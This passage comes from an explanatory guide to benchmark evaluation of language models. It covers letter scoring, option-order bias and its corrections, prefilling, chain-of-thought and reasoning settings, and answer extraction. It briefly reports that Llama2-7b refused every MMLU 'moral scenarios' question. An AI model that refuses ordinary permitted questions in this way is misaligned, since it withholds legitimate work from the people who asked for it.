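This probably also explains why the weakest models gained. GPT-NeoX-20B, Falcon-7B and RedPajama scored close to chance on the letters, so they could barely match answers to labels, but the probability of an answer's text still gave some indication of whether it was right. For LLaMA-65B, which handled the letters well, scoring the text mostly added noise. Hugging Face doesn't explain why Falcon-40B lost only 3 points while LLaMA-65B lost 15.

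During the investigation, volunteers changed the Harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model. Hugging Face didn't declare a best method. Comparing only the four letters gave higher scores on average than the Harness method, but it worried that this restriction might help the weaker models too much.

### When the most probable letter is not the answer

The eight models in the dispute were base models, which tend to produce a letter after five examples that each end in a letter. An instruction-tuned model may instead start with "Sure!" or repeat part of the question. Letter scoring then compares the probabilities of four letters at a point where the model was unlikely to write any of them.

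Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the most probable letter differs from the answer that the model goes on to write. They told six instruction-tuned models to give only a single letter, with no solved examples, and used a trained classifier to find the choice in each response. In a sequel, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, added Google's Gemma-7b. These are the results on MMLU, in percent:

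| Model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, most probable letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7b | 56.8 | 50.8 | 30.2 |
| Llama2-7b | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama2-13b | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Mistral-7b v0.1 | 15.1 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Llama2-70b | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral-7b v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |

The two readings of Llama2-7b give different answers on half the questions, but their accuracy scores are only 6 points apart. Many of the mismatches must therefore be between two wrong answers, or cancel out across questions. A researcher who wants to know what the model chose on a particular question can't assume the readings agree because their scores are similar.

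On survey questions about public issues, the mismatch rate between Llama2-7b's letter scores and its written answers reached 66.2%. Refusals caused part of this, because letter scoring yields a choice even when the model declines to choose in its written response. Refusals can also affect tests of knowledge. Llama2-7b refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so it failed that subject on its written answers.

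As an attempted remedy, the researchers added a dummy example ending in "Answer: C" to the survey prompt. Letter scoring then selected C about 85% of the time for Llama2-70b, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly.

A better remedy is to start the model's reply for it, which evaluators call prefilling. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, began each reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and then scored the letters. This also deals with the ambiguity of an initial "A", which could be the chosen option or the first word of "A possible answer could be C". Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 33.9% to 72.1%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 63.1% to 68.4%. But Gemma reached 70.2% with just an extra instruction in the prompt, so most of its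 improvement didn't depend on prefilling. Llama reached only 63.7% with the instruction alone.

Evaluators can check for this problem before scoring. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, recommend adding up the next-token probabilities of all the permitted answers and treating a median total below one half as a warning. They tested a prompt that quotes a multiple-choice question and asks how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted replies. In one case, Qwen3-4B put nearly all its probability on A, the answer to the quoted question, and about five trillionths on the five numbers combined. Software that compares only the five numbers would still return a forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, such forecasts were no better than chance at separating the questions the reader got right from the rest.

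A score can be useful even when the total probability is low. Guo and colleagues also tested a confidence measure that compares "True" with "False". Those two words had almost no probability, but the ratio between their probabilities still gave some indication of whether an answer was correct.

### Preferences for letters and positions

A model may also favor certain letters regardless of the answers they label. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, moved every correct answer in MMLU to the same letter and measured accuracy again. LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% with the original answer key, 68.2% with every correct answer at A and 41.2% with every correct answer at D. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy ranged from 60.9% at D to 74.2% at C. On 1,000 questions with a balanced key, LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%.

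If a test's correct answers are spread evenly across the letters, such a preference lowers the score only when it overrides an answer the model would otherwise get right. Suppose a model can answer half the questions on a four-option test and picks A for the rest. With evenly spread answers it scores 62.5%, the same as it would get by choosing at random on the questions it can't answer. It would score 100% if all the correct answers were at A and 50% if none were.

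Zheng and colleagues tried to separate a preference for the letter itself (token bias) from a preference for a place in the list (position bias). They measured the standard deviation of accuracy across the four correct letters, which was 5.5 points for GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU. When they shuffled the labels, so that the list might run B, D, A, C, the standard deviation was still 5.1. When they removed the labels and had the model write out its chosen option, it fell to 1.0. They concluded that token bias was a primary cause. The results are reasonable evidence for this, but removing the labels also changed how they read the answer, so the labels may not account for the whole drop. Several other models, including LLaMA-30B, still showed a clear bias without labels.

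*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) moved the correct answers of 400 legal questions through all four places for three models and found instead that position mattered more than the label. However, those models saw the options without the question, so they had much less information. The relative strength of the two biases probably varies with the model and the task.

### Correcting for the order

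Shuffling the options once stops an uneven answer key from rewarding a model's favorite letter, but the preference can still override knowledge. A more thorough correction, which Zheng and colleagues call cyclic permutation, rotates the options so that each one appears at every letter exactly once. The evaluator then averages each option's probability over the n orders:

P(option) = (1/n) × the sum, over the n orders, of P(the letter that holds the option in that order)

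*Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) gives an example with a compressed version of the small model Qwen3-0.6B. The model was asked what would be most useful at home during a power failure, with the options shown in four different orders. It chose A every time, so it picked the correct option, flashlights and batteries, only once. Averaging each option's probability over the four orders meant that the preference for A helped every option equally, and flashlights and batteries then came first with 0.38, against 0.24 for the runner-up.

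The order of the options strongly affects the answers of models this small. Across four benchmarks, the uncompressed Qwen3-0.6B changed its answer on 77% of questions under at least one of eight orders, and Qwen3-1.7B did so on 55%. Averaging each model's predictions over four orders raised accuracy by 5.3 and 3.8 points, so a preference for certain letters or positions had been making the models miss some questions they could otherwise answer correctly. But the higher score measures accuracy when each question is asked four times. To measure accuracy when each question is asked once, an evaluator should mark each order separately and average the four accuracies. This still removes the effect of where the correct options appear in the answer key, but doesn't include the gain from combining predictions.

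Rotation requires one model run per option for every question, so Zheng and colleagues also developed PriDe, a correction that needs fewer runs. It assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to the model's general bias toward that letter multiplied by the probability it gives to the option's content. To estimate the biases, the evaluator rotates the options for a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, and averages each letter's log-probability over the orders. Every letter has held every option once, so the options' content contributes equally to all the averages, and any remaining difference between letters comes from the bias. For the other questions, the evaluator divides each letter's probability by its bias. If the biases are 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each of the others, and a question gives A 0.40 and B 0.35, the division gives A 1.0 and B 1.75, so the recorded answer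 changes from A to B. The procedure doesn't use the answer key.

Ok and colleagues show that the two kinds of correction fix different things. When each option appears equally often at each letter, they prove that

unevenness of letter choices = flip rate × positional skew

Unevenness is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers. It is the product of the flip rate, which is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes with the order, and the skew, which is the same standard deviation computed on those questions alone. A model with a flip rate of 40% and a skew of 0.05 therefore has the same unevenness, 0.02, as one with a flip rate of 10% and a skew of 0.20. Dividing out the letter preference mainly lowers the skew and makes almost none of the changing answers stable. Combining each order with its reverse makes about a third of them stable. Both methods roughly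 halve the range of accuracy across correct letters. Some of the newly stable answers are wrong in every order, so a lower flip rate should be reported alongside the model's accuracy.

Part of the apparent bias can also come from letter scoring itself. Gemma-7b and Llama2-7b, the two models with mismatch rates above 50%, showed less letter bias in their written answers than in their letter probabilities, even after PriDe correction of those probabilities. Wang and colleagues found no such advantage for Mistral-7b, whose first token usually matched its written answer.

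### Order effects in newer models

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment of moving the correct answers, this time with newer models and written answers. The table gives the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions on the English MMLU with thinking modes off.

| Model | Direct answer, no examples | Direct answer, five examples | Chain-of-thought, no examples | Chain-of-thought, five examples |
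|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias. The smallest model does have a larger gap than the rest, but Qwen3-235B has a larger gap than Qwen3-8B when both answer directly. Chain-of-thought reduces the gap more consistently than model size does. Solved examples sometimes make the gap much larger, possibly because the correct letters in the examples were unevenly spread.

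A model with a small gap in English can have a large one in another language. With chain-of-thought and no examples, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 2.9 in English and 29.5 in Arabic.

Li and colleagues describe models with extended reasoning as nearly immune to option order, although they tested only two, both from DeepSeek. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) gives broader support. Ku shuffled the options of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test for eight reasoning models. Shuffling changed the accuracy of the six stronger models, which scored between 93% and 99%, by at most 0.3 percentage points. The two small models switched between right and wrong answers on 25% to 30% of the questions, about equally often in each direction. Much of this switching was probably due to random sampling rather than option order,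 because even with the order fixed, the smaller model gave the same answer all five times on only 35% of the questions.

A highly accurate model also can't change many of its answers when the options are reordered. Ok and colleagues show that the flip rate can't exceed the number of options times the error rate, because a question whose answer changes must be answered wrongly at least once. A model that is 98% accurate over all rotations of five options can therefore change its answer on at most 10% of the questions.

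Order effects persist in strong models on less clear-cut questions. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests, found that reordering the options could still cause errors in frontier models. On one small dataset, reordering changed Grok 4's score more than random sampling did. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) asked four models which of two attributes they would rather see improved, a question with no correct answer. The order had almost no effect on GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemma4-31B, but Claude-Sonnet-5 and Qwen3.8-27B reversed nearly half of their decisive choices when the options were swapped.

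### What to fix before a run

The style of the option labels has a small effect on accuracy. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 67.2% on MMLU with A to D, 67.0% with lower-case letters, 66.5% with letters in parentheses and 65.8% with numbers. Placing the choices before the question can lower accuracy more. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that this change reduced Llama 3.1 8B's score from 63.9% to 48.0%.

The space before the letter needs care, as it does before an answer text in likelihood scoring. Some evaluators put the space in the prompt and score the bare letter "A", while others score " A". *Mind the Gap* compared the two conventions on 15 models and found that all of them had higher accuracy on MMLU when the space was scored with the letter, usually by less than 3 points. That difference was enough for Qwen 2.5 72B to replace Llama 3.1 70B Instruct at the top of the ranking. On HellaSwag, Qwen 2.5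 72B gained more than 11 points. With numbered options, some tokenisers split " 1" and " 2" into a space and a digit. The evaluator must then compare the digits, since the first token is the same for every option.

An evaluation should at least shuffle the answer options once, with a recorded random seed, and show every model the same order. A full rotation of the options is worth the extra runs for small models and for tests in languages other than English.

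The number of examples affects both accuracy and bias. Five examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU from 63.9% to 65.8%, but examples can also bias a model towards the letters given as their answers. Five examples can include all four letters, but not equally often. Models being compared should get the same examples in the same order.

The readout should suit the model. Letter scoring works for base models that can already use the labels, a skill they acquire only partway through training. For instruction-tuned models, reading the letter from the written response is closer to what a user would see, although finding it in a longer response can introduce errors. If letter scoring is necessary for such a model, the evaluator can prefill the reply and record the total probability of the letters on each question. Khan and colleagues used plain prompts without prefilling, and that total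 averaged 79% for Qwen3-0.6B and 73% for Qwen3-1.7B, so letter scoring ignored about a quarter of the probability.

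## Letting the model reason before it answers

A direct answer works well when the model only has to recall something, as with iron and the Earth's core, but less well when a problem takes several steps, because the model can't write out the steps before it answers. Evaluators therefore often let the model produce a chain-of-thought first.

### From worked examples to thinking modes

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this by changing the solved examples in a few-shot prompt. They added a few sentences of reasoning to each answer, as in this reworded version of one of their examples:

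```
Question: Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each.
How many does he have now?
Answer: Two cans of 3 make 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11.
```

A model shown worked examples tends to work through the next question in the same way. In one test problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After examples that gave only the answers, the model answered 27. After worked examples, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

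Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got a similar effect without examples by starting the model's answer with "Let's think step by step". Their method runs the model twice. The model first writes out its reasoning. It is then given the question, the reasoning and a phrase to complete, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The two models are text-davinci-002, a version of InstructGPT, and Google's PaLM 540B.

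| Prompt | text-davinci-002 | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no examples | 10.4 | 12.5 |
| Direct answer, eight examples | 15.6 | 17.9 |
| "Let's think step by step", no examples | 40.7 | 43.0 |
| Eight examples with reasoning | 48.7 | 56.9 |

These gains depended on the model and the problem. Wei and colleagues found no benefit in models below roughly 100 billion parameters, because the smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. On single-step problems, the gains were very small or negative.

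The measured gain from reasoning also depends on how well the evaluator elicits direct answers. One of Kojima and colleagues' tasks asks whether a coin is still heads up after four people have each flipped it or left it alone. With one answer phrase, text-davinci-002 scored 12.8% directly and 91.4% with reasoning, a gain of 79 points. With the plainer phrase "The answer is", it scored 53.8% and 87.8%, a gain of 34 points. Random guessing should give about 50%, so the 12.8% score is probably due more to a badly chosen phrase than to an inability to track the coin.

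Today evaluators often use a reasoning model, which reasons before it answers without needing examples or an instruction to do so. Developers usually train such models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. They can also train a small model to imitate the written reasoning of a large one, a method called distillation. Many services let the user switch the reasoning on and off or choose an effort level, such as low, medium or high. Ku notes that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro return only a summary of their reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1 returns the full text.

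### Why written steps can change the answer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that compute each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers. This limits how many operations the model can perform in sequence before it produces a token. When the model writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of its input, and the next computation can start from it. In the apple problem, the model only has to add 6 to the 3 it has already written.

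*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in the class AC⁰ if it answers at once. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. With T written steps, the transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) also finds that the added power grows with the number of steps. It notes that such results show what a transformer could compute with the right parameters, which training may not find.

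Each extra token gives the model more computation, even if the token is meaningless. To test whether this explained the gains from chain-of-thought prompting, Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots as long as the required equation before answering. Accuracy was about the same as with direct answers, and so was accuracy when the reasoning came after the answer, so the worked examples weren't merely helping the model recall relevant knowledge. Writing only an equation helped on problems with one or two steps but did little on GSM8K, where much of the difficulty is turning the story into an equation.

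Newer models can make some use of meaningless tokens. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from them on common benchmarks. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 fairly easy competition problems and forced an immediate answer by prefilling the reply with "Answer:". The model solved 45%. It solved 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 were added after the problem, and repeating the problem five times had the same effect. Extending the count to 3,000 brought no further gain. With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, the model solved 90.6%, so most of the gain from reasoning must come from what the model writes rather than from the extra computation alone.

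An evaluator who wants a strictly immediate answer should therefore check for filler as well as reasoning. When *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) told Kimi K2.5 not to reason in words and showed it examples with filler, the model wrote filler of its own in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, 25 counting tokens raised its accuracy on systems of equations from 28.7% to 45.8%.

Giving one model's reasoning to another also tests how much the text matters. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with seven open-weight reasoning models on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Models that read the same reasoning had almost the same accuracy, and the choice of reasoning text explained about 99% of the variation in accuracy. Cutting off the last tenth of the text lowered that figure to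 65%. Reasoning usually ends by stating its conclusion, so much of the effect comes from the second model copying that conclusion.

### Which questions gained from prompted reasoning

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, found that chain-of-thought helps mainly with symbolic tasks, mathematics and logic. They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought with direct answers, which made 1,218 comparisons in total. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking the state of a coin), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain-of-thought and 56.1% without it.

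They then ran their own tests with 14 models on 20 datasets. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, but were small or absent on CommonsenseQA, PIQA, Social IQA, WinoGrande and both parts of ARC. On the 13 datasets that tested knowledge, common sense or informal reasoning, 59 of the 182 comparisons showed a statistically significant gain. Nearly half of those gains were on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro.

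MMLU includes mathematics, so Sprague and colleagues split its questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Questions with the sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain from chain-of-thought. This is good evidence that the gain is associated with calculation, but an evaluator can't use this test to sort questions in advance, because the sign may appear only in the model's response.

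Sprague and colleagues also tested which part of the work benefits, planning or execution. In the apple problem, setting up 23 − 20 + 6 is planning and getting 9 from it is execution. They had models write each plan in a formal language, as a Python program for mathematics or as a set of logical formulas. Then the model answered immediately, the model worked through the plan in writing, or a Python interpreter or theorem prover executed the plan. On many of the datasets, answering immediately from the plan produced only a small part of the gain. Working through the plan did much better, and in most cases the external software did better still. So chain-of-thought helped these models mainly by letting them carry out calculations they could already set up.

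Sprague and colleagues don't count the 0.7-point difference on other tasks as a success for chain-of-thought, because chain-of-thought uses more computation than answering directly. They suggest that a fair comparison would use the same amount of computation for direct answers, for example by combining the answers to several prompts.

### Asking a reasoning model to reason

Sprague and colleagues studied prompting, mostly in models not trained to reason at length. A reasoning model already reasons before it answers, so a prompt telling it to do so adds less. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, compared "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer without any explanation or thinking. They used the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, and asked each question 25 times per condition.

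Among models without built-in reasoning, average accuracy rose by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 11.7% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.4% for GPT-4o-mini, though the last gain was not statistically significant. Among reasoning models, it rose by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini but fell by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and responses took 20% to 80% longer. The accuracy changes all appear to be in percentage points.

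Even the larger gains probably overstate how much the phrase improves accuracy in ordinary use. Many of the models without built-in reasoning wrote a short chain-of-thought when the prompt didn't say whether to reason, so the instruction to answer directly stopped them from reasoning as they otherwise would have.

Telling a reasoning model to be brief has just as little effect, because the reasoning happens before the visible reply. Ku tested eight reasoning models on the 1,037 law school admission questions with three prompts: a plain request for the answer, a detailed method for reasoning, and an order to respond with only the letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and no model showed a significant difference. An "answer only" prompt therefore doesn't measure how well a reasoning model answers without reasoning, even if every recorded reply is a single letter.

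### Turning the reasoning off

To measure what the reasoning contributes, the evaluator has to switch it off, which was possible for only two of Ku's eight models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The table shows their accuracy in percent with and without reasoning. The last two columns show how many questions each model got right in only one of the two settings.

| Model and questions | On | Off | Right only with it on | Right only with it off |
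|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, all | 98.8 | 95.5 | 38 | 3 |
| GPT-5, logical reasoning | 99.1 | 95.3 | 26 | 2 |
| GPT-5, reading comprehension | 98.5 | 95.8 | 12 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4, all | 97.9 | 95.4 | 33 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4, logical reasoning | 97.9 | 94.0 | 28 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4, reading comprehension | 97.8 | 97.5 | 5 | 4 |

There was little room for improvement, so differences of 3.4 and 2.5 points mean that reasoning removed about three quarters of GPT-5's errors and more than half of Claude's. Claude gained almost entirely on logical reasoning, much as one would expect from the 2024 results. GPT-5 also gained on reading comprehension, which one would not expect from those results.

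On a newer test of 77 questions, published after both models' training data ended, switching reasoning off lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 5.2 points and Claude's by 7.8. These drops amount to only four and six questions, and GPT-5's is not statistically significant. Still, there is reason to expect larger drops on new questions than on older tests, because the models may have seen the older tests in training and could give memorised answers without reasoning.

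With reasoning off, the models Ku tested may still have reasoned in their visible replies, because the plain prompt asked for the answer but didn't forbid an explanation. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in six models, using yes/no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. GPT-5.5 judged whether the text before each answer contained at least one step of inference, and its judgments agreed with those of human annotators 98.8% of the time. With its thinking mode disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out some reasoning in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions.

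Lei and colleagues then gave a strict instruction to write only the answer. On open-ended questions, the share of responses containing only an answer rose from almost zero to roughly 40% across the five models whose thinking mode could be fully disabled, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. Most responses still contained extra text, so the drop could be larger if every response gave only the answer. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on yes/no and multiple-choice questions. A comparison of "thinking on" with "thinking off" may therefore compare long reasoning with short reasoning rather than none, particularly when the model has no options to choose from.

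Some models have no setting that turns reasoning off. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) could test OpenAI's o-series models only at low, medium and high effort. For open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1, they prefilled the reply with an empty reasoning block so that the model went straight to its answer. This workaround is reasonable, but the model may not have been trained on replies like this, which could partly explain a low score.

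### Training with and without reasoning

*Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods instead of settings. The researchers had one teacher model, Qwen3-235B, answer the same prompts with its thinking mode on and off. They then trained one set of base models on the answers with reasoning and another on the ordinary answers. The table shows average accuracy in percent after training on general-purpose data. The number before each arrow is for models trained on ordinary answers, and the number after it is for models trained on answers with reasoning.

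| Tasks | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, multiple-choice | 49.6 → 43.5 | 72.0 → 75.6 | 82.3 → 90.4 |
| General, open-ended | 24.9 → 41.3 | 52.2 → 64.7 | 66.1 → 74.2 |
| Mathematics, multiple-choice | 28.6 → 29.9 | 60.3 → 70.9 | 76.2 → 90.9 |
| Mathematics, open-ended | 17.7 → 22.4 | 39.9 → 55.4 | 53.6 → 74.7 |

The gains extend well beyond mathematics, which suggests that the narrow pattern of gains seen in 2024 doesn't fully apply to models trained to reason. However, the general open-ended tasks include reading comprehension and following instructions, so they differ from the commonsense tests that showed no gain in 2024. The type of training data also mattered. When the data was mostly mathematics, the smallest model scored 8.2% on general open-ended tasks after reasoning training, compared with 31.8% after ordinary training.

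The ordinary answers may also have included some reasoning. Lei and colleagues observed the same teacher model explaining its answers with thinking mode off, even when they asked only for the chosen option. If its ordinary answers on mathematics contained short worked solutions, the table understates the difference between answering with reasoning and without it.

These comparisons match models by size but not by computation, and the reasoning outputs were 5 to 20 times as long. When Boizard and colleagues compared models trained with the same amount of computation, ordinary training did at least as well at every size they tested, because the same computation could train a larger model. On general multiple-choice tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary training matched a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model while using a fifth of the training computation. When they counted the computation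 used to answer, reasoning was competitive mainly on open-ended tasks, for models with at least 7 billion parameters.

Whether to equalise computation depends on the question. If the aim is to find out whether a model can solve a problem at all, there is no reason to stop it from reasoning first. Choosing between two systems on a fixed computing budget requires scores obtained with the same amount of computation. Before crediting a gain to the content of the reasoning, an evaluator has to rule out that direct answers would improve as much with the same computation.

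### When reasoning lowers accuracy

Chain-of-thought prompting can turn a right answer into a wrong one. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) tested MedGemma, a model trained on medical text, on 4,183 medical questions. Step-by-step prompting corrected 512 wrong answers but made 750 right ones wrong, which lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. In one case the model identified organophosphate poisoning and named atropine as the antidote, but then continued reasoning and chose neostigmine, which would make the patient worse. The paper suggests that explicit reasoning overrode more reliable patterns of medical judgment that the model had absorbed in training, but the counts don't test this explanation.

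Some tasks may be hard to do in words. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* tested models on tasks where deliberation makes people perform worse. Chain-of-thought also reduced the models' performance on several of these tasks, including recognising images and learning categories whose rules have exceptions. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) reports average drops of 4.6% in locating objects in images, 4.8% in counting them, and 3.3% on questions that combine an image with outside knowledge.

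Reasoning can also lead a model to use irrelevant information. Gema and colleagues wrote questions with a trivial answer, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, and inserted unrelated statements about probabilities. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. Its written reasoning often included the simple answer and then returned to the distracting numbers. Gema and colleagues designed these questions to provoke the failure, and they found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM8K.

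The study measured the effect of reasoning length in two ways. It asked models for different amounts of reasoning, and it also drew five responses to each question and ranked them by length. On questions with five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest responses to 30% for the longest. Accuracy showed no such fall when the requested amount of reasoning varied. A response that goes wrong early may become long because of the mistake, so the ranking alone can't show that length causes errors.

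The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, and that wrong answers often follow longer reasoning than right ones. Harder questions produce both longer reasoning and more errors, which would create this pattern even if length did no harm. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) separates GPQA Diamond questions by difficulty. On medium questions, DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 10,900 tokens when right and 16,000 when wrong. On hard questions, it averaged 17,900 in both cases. Difficulty therefore seems to explain some, though perhaps not all, of the association between longer reasoning and wrong answers.

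Reasoning often makes no difference. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that longer reasoning doesn't reliably help with knowledge questions, which makes sense because a model can't deduce a fact it never learned. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that more reasoning effort didn't significantly change scores on two tests of understanding other people's beliefs and intentions. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, Gemma4-31B did about equally well with thinking on or off on four tasks where it already scored near the maximum. Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking off when the prompt had one solved example.

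Finally, a lower score may be partly due to the answer key. On MNLI, reasoning lowered accuracy for five of Chen and colleagues' seven models. The study used questions that had each been judged by 100 people, who often disagreed. For four of those five models, reasoning moved the probabilities assigned to the three possible answers closer to the spread of human judgments. Accuracy doesn't reflect this change because it depends only on whether the model's top answer matches the key.

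### Settings that change the score

The token limit comes first, because a model that runs out of tokens may never state an answer. A limit that suits the average question can cut off responses to hard ones. In the GPQA Diamond figures above, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 8,100 tokens on easy questions, less than half of what it used on hard ones. A limit of 10,000 would therefore do the most harm on hard questions, where reasoning is most likely to be needed. The evaluator should count the responses that reach the limit, and raise the limit if there are more than a trivial number.

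Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. A temperature of zero amounts to greedy decoding, which Wei, Kojima and Sprague and their colleagues all used, and higher values make less probable tokens more likely to be chosen. Gema and colleagues set it to 1.0 for the closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and to 0.6, the recommended value, for models with public weights. With sampling, the score can vary from run to run, so evaluators should run the test several times and report the average and the spread.

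Asking a model the same question many times can show changes that don't appear in its average accuracy. In Meincke and colleagues' tests, step-by-step prompting generally raised the average accuracy of models without built-in reasoning. But the share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got right in all 25 attempts fell by 17.2%, because the reasoning introduced occasional errors on easy questions even as it helped with some difficult ones.

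Evaluators can combine several responses to a question by majority vote, a method called self-consistency. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) drew 40 responses per question and took the most common final answer. In Kojima and colleagues' tests with the step-by-step instruction, voting raised PaLM 540B's score on GSM8K from 43.0% to 70.1%. Voting helps when the right answer is the most common one. On a yes/no question, the majority of five responses is right 68% of the time if the model answers correctly 60% of the time, but only 32% of the time if the model answers correctly 40% of the time.

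Voting helps strong models less, since they tend to repeat the same answer. In Ku's study, voting over five responses raised the scores of the two small models by 3.9 and 4.9 points, and those of the six stronger models by less than 2. GPT-5 scored 97.3% with its first responses and 99.0% with voting. But it had scored 98.8% with single responses in the baseline run, so most of the apparent gain may come from an unusually poor set of first responses.

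Taking a vote among several responses is different from counting a question as solved if any of them is right. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) ran models five times on GPQA Diamond and concluded that a conventional model is very likely to produce a line of reasoning as accurate as the best reasoning model's. But someone still has to identify the right response. With four options, five random guesses include the right answer 76% of the time, so a high "best of five" score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of ability.

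Evaluators should record the effort setting and also check how many tokens the model used. Gema and colleagues found that asking for a larger budget produced longer reasoning, but the correlation was modest, so the average number of tokens used is more informative than the number requested.

The company that hosts a model may ignore the effort setting. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a test of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 32 runs per host and high effort requested. Several hosts had a median score of 93.3%, but Microsoft Azure had 80.0%. Azure was running old software that ignored the effort setting and treated every request as medium. After Microsoft fixed this, Azure's score also rose to 93.3%. Another host scored 36.7%, probably because it served a heavily compressed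 version of the model. An unexpectedly low number of reasoning tokens can show that a host is ignoring the effort setting, and running a few questions through a second host can help reveal other faults.

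## Extracting the answer from what the model writes

When a model reasons before it answers, its choice is usually near the end of a text that may run to thousands of words. To mark the response, the evaluator needs one rule for finding the final answer and another for comparing it with the answer key. Either rule can fail on a correct response. For example, when the correct option is B, iron, a script that searches for "Final answer:" finds nothing in a response that ends "so the core must be iron". If the response ends "Final answer: B) iron", a script that copies everything after the phrase gets "B) iron", which doesn't exactly match the "B" in the key.

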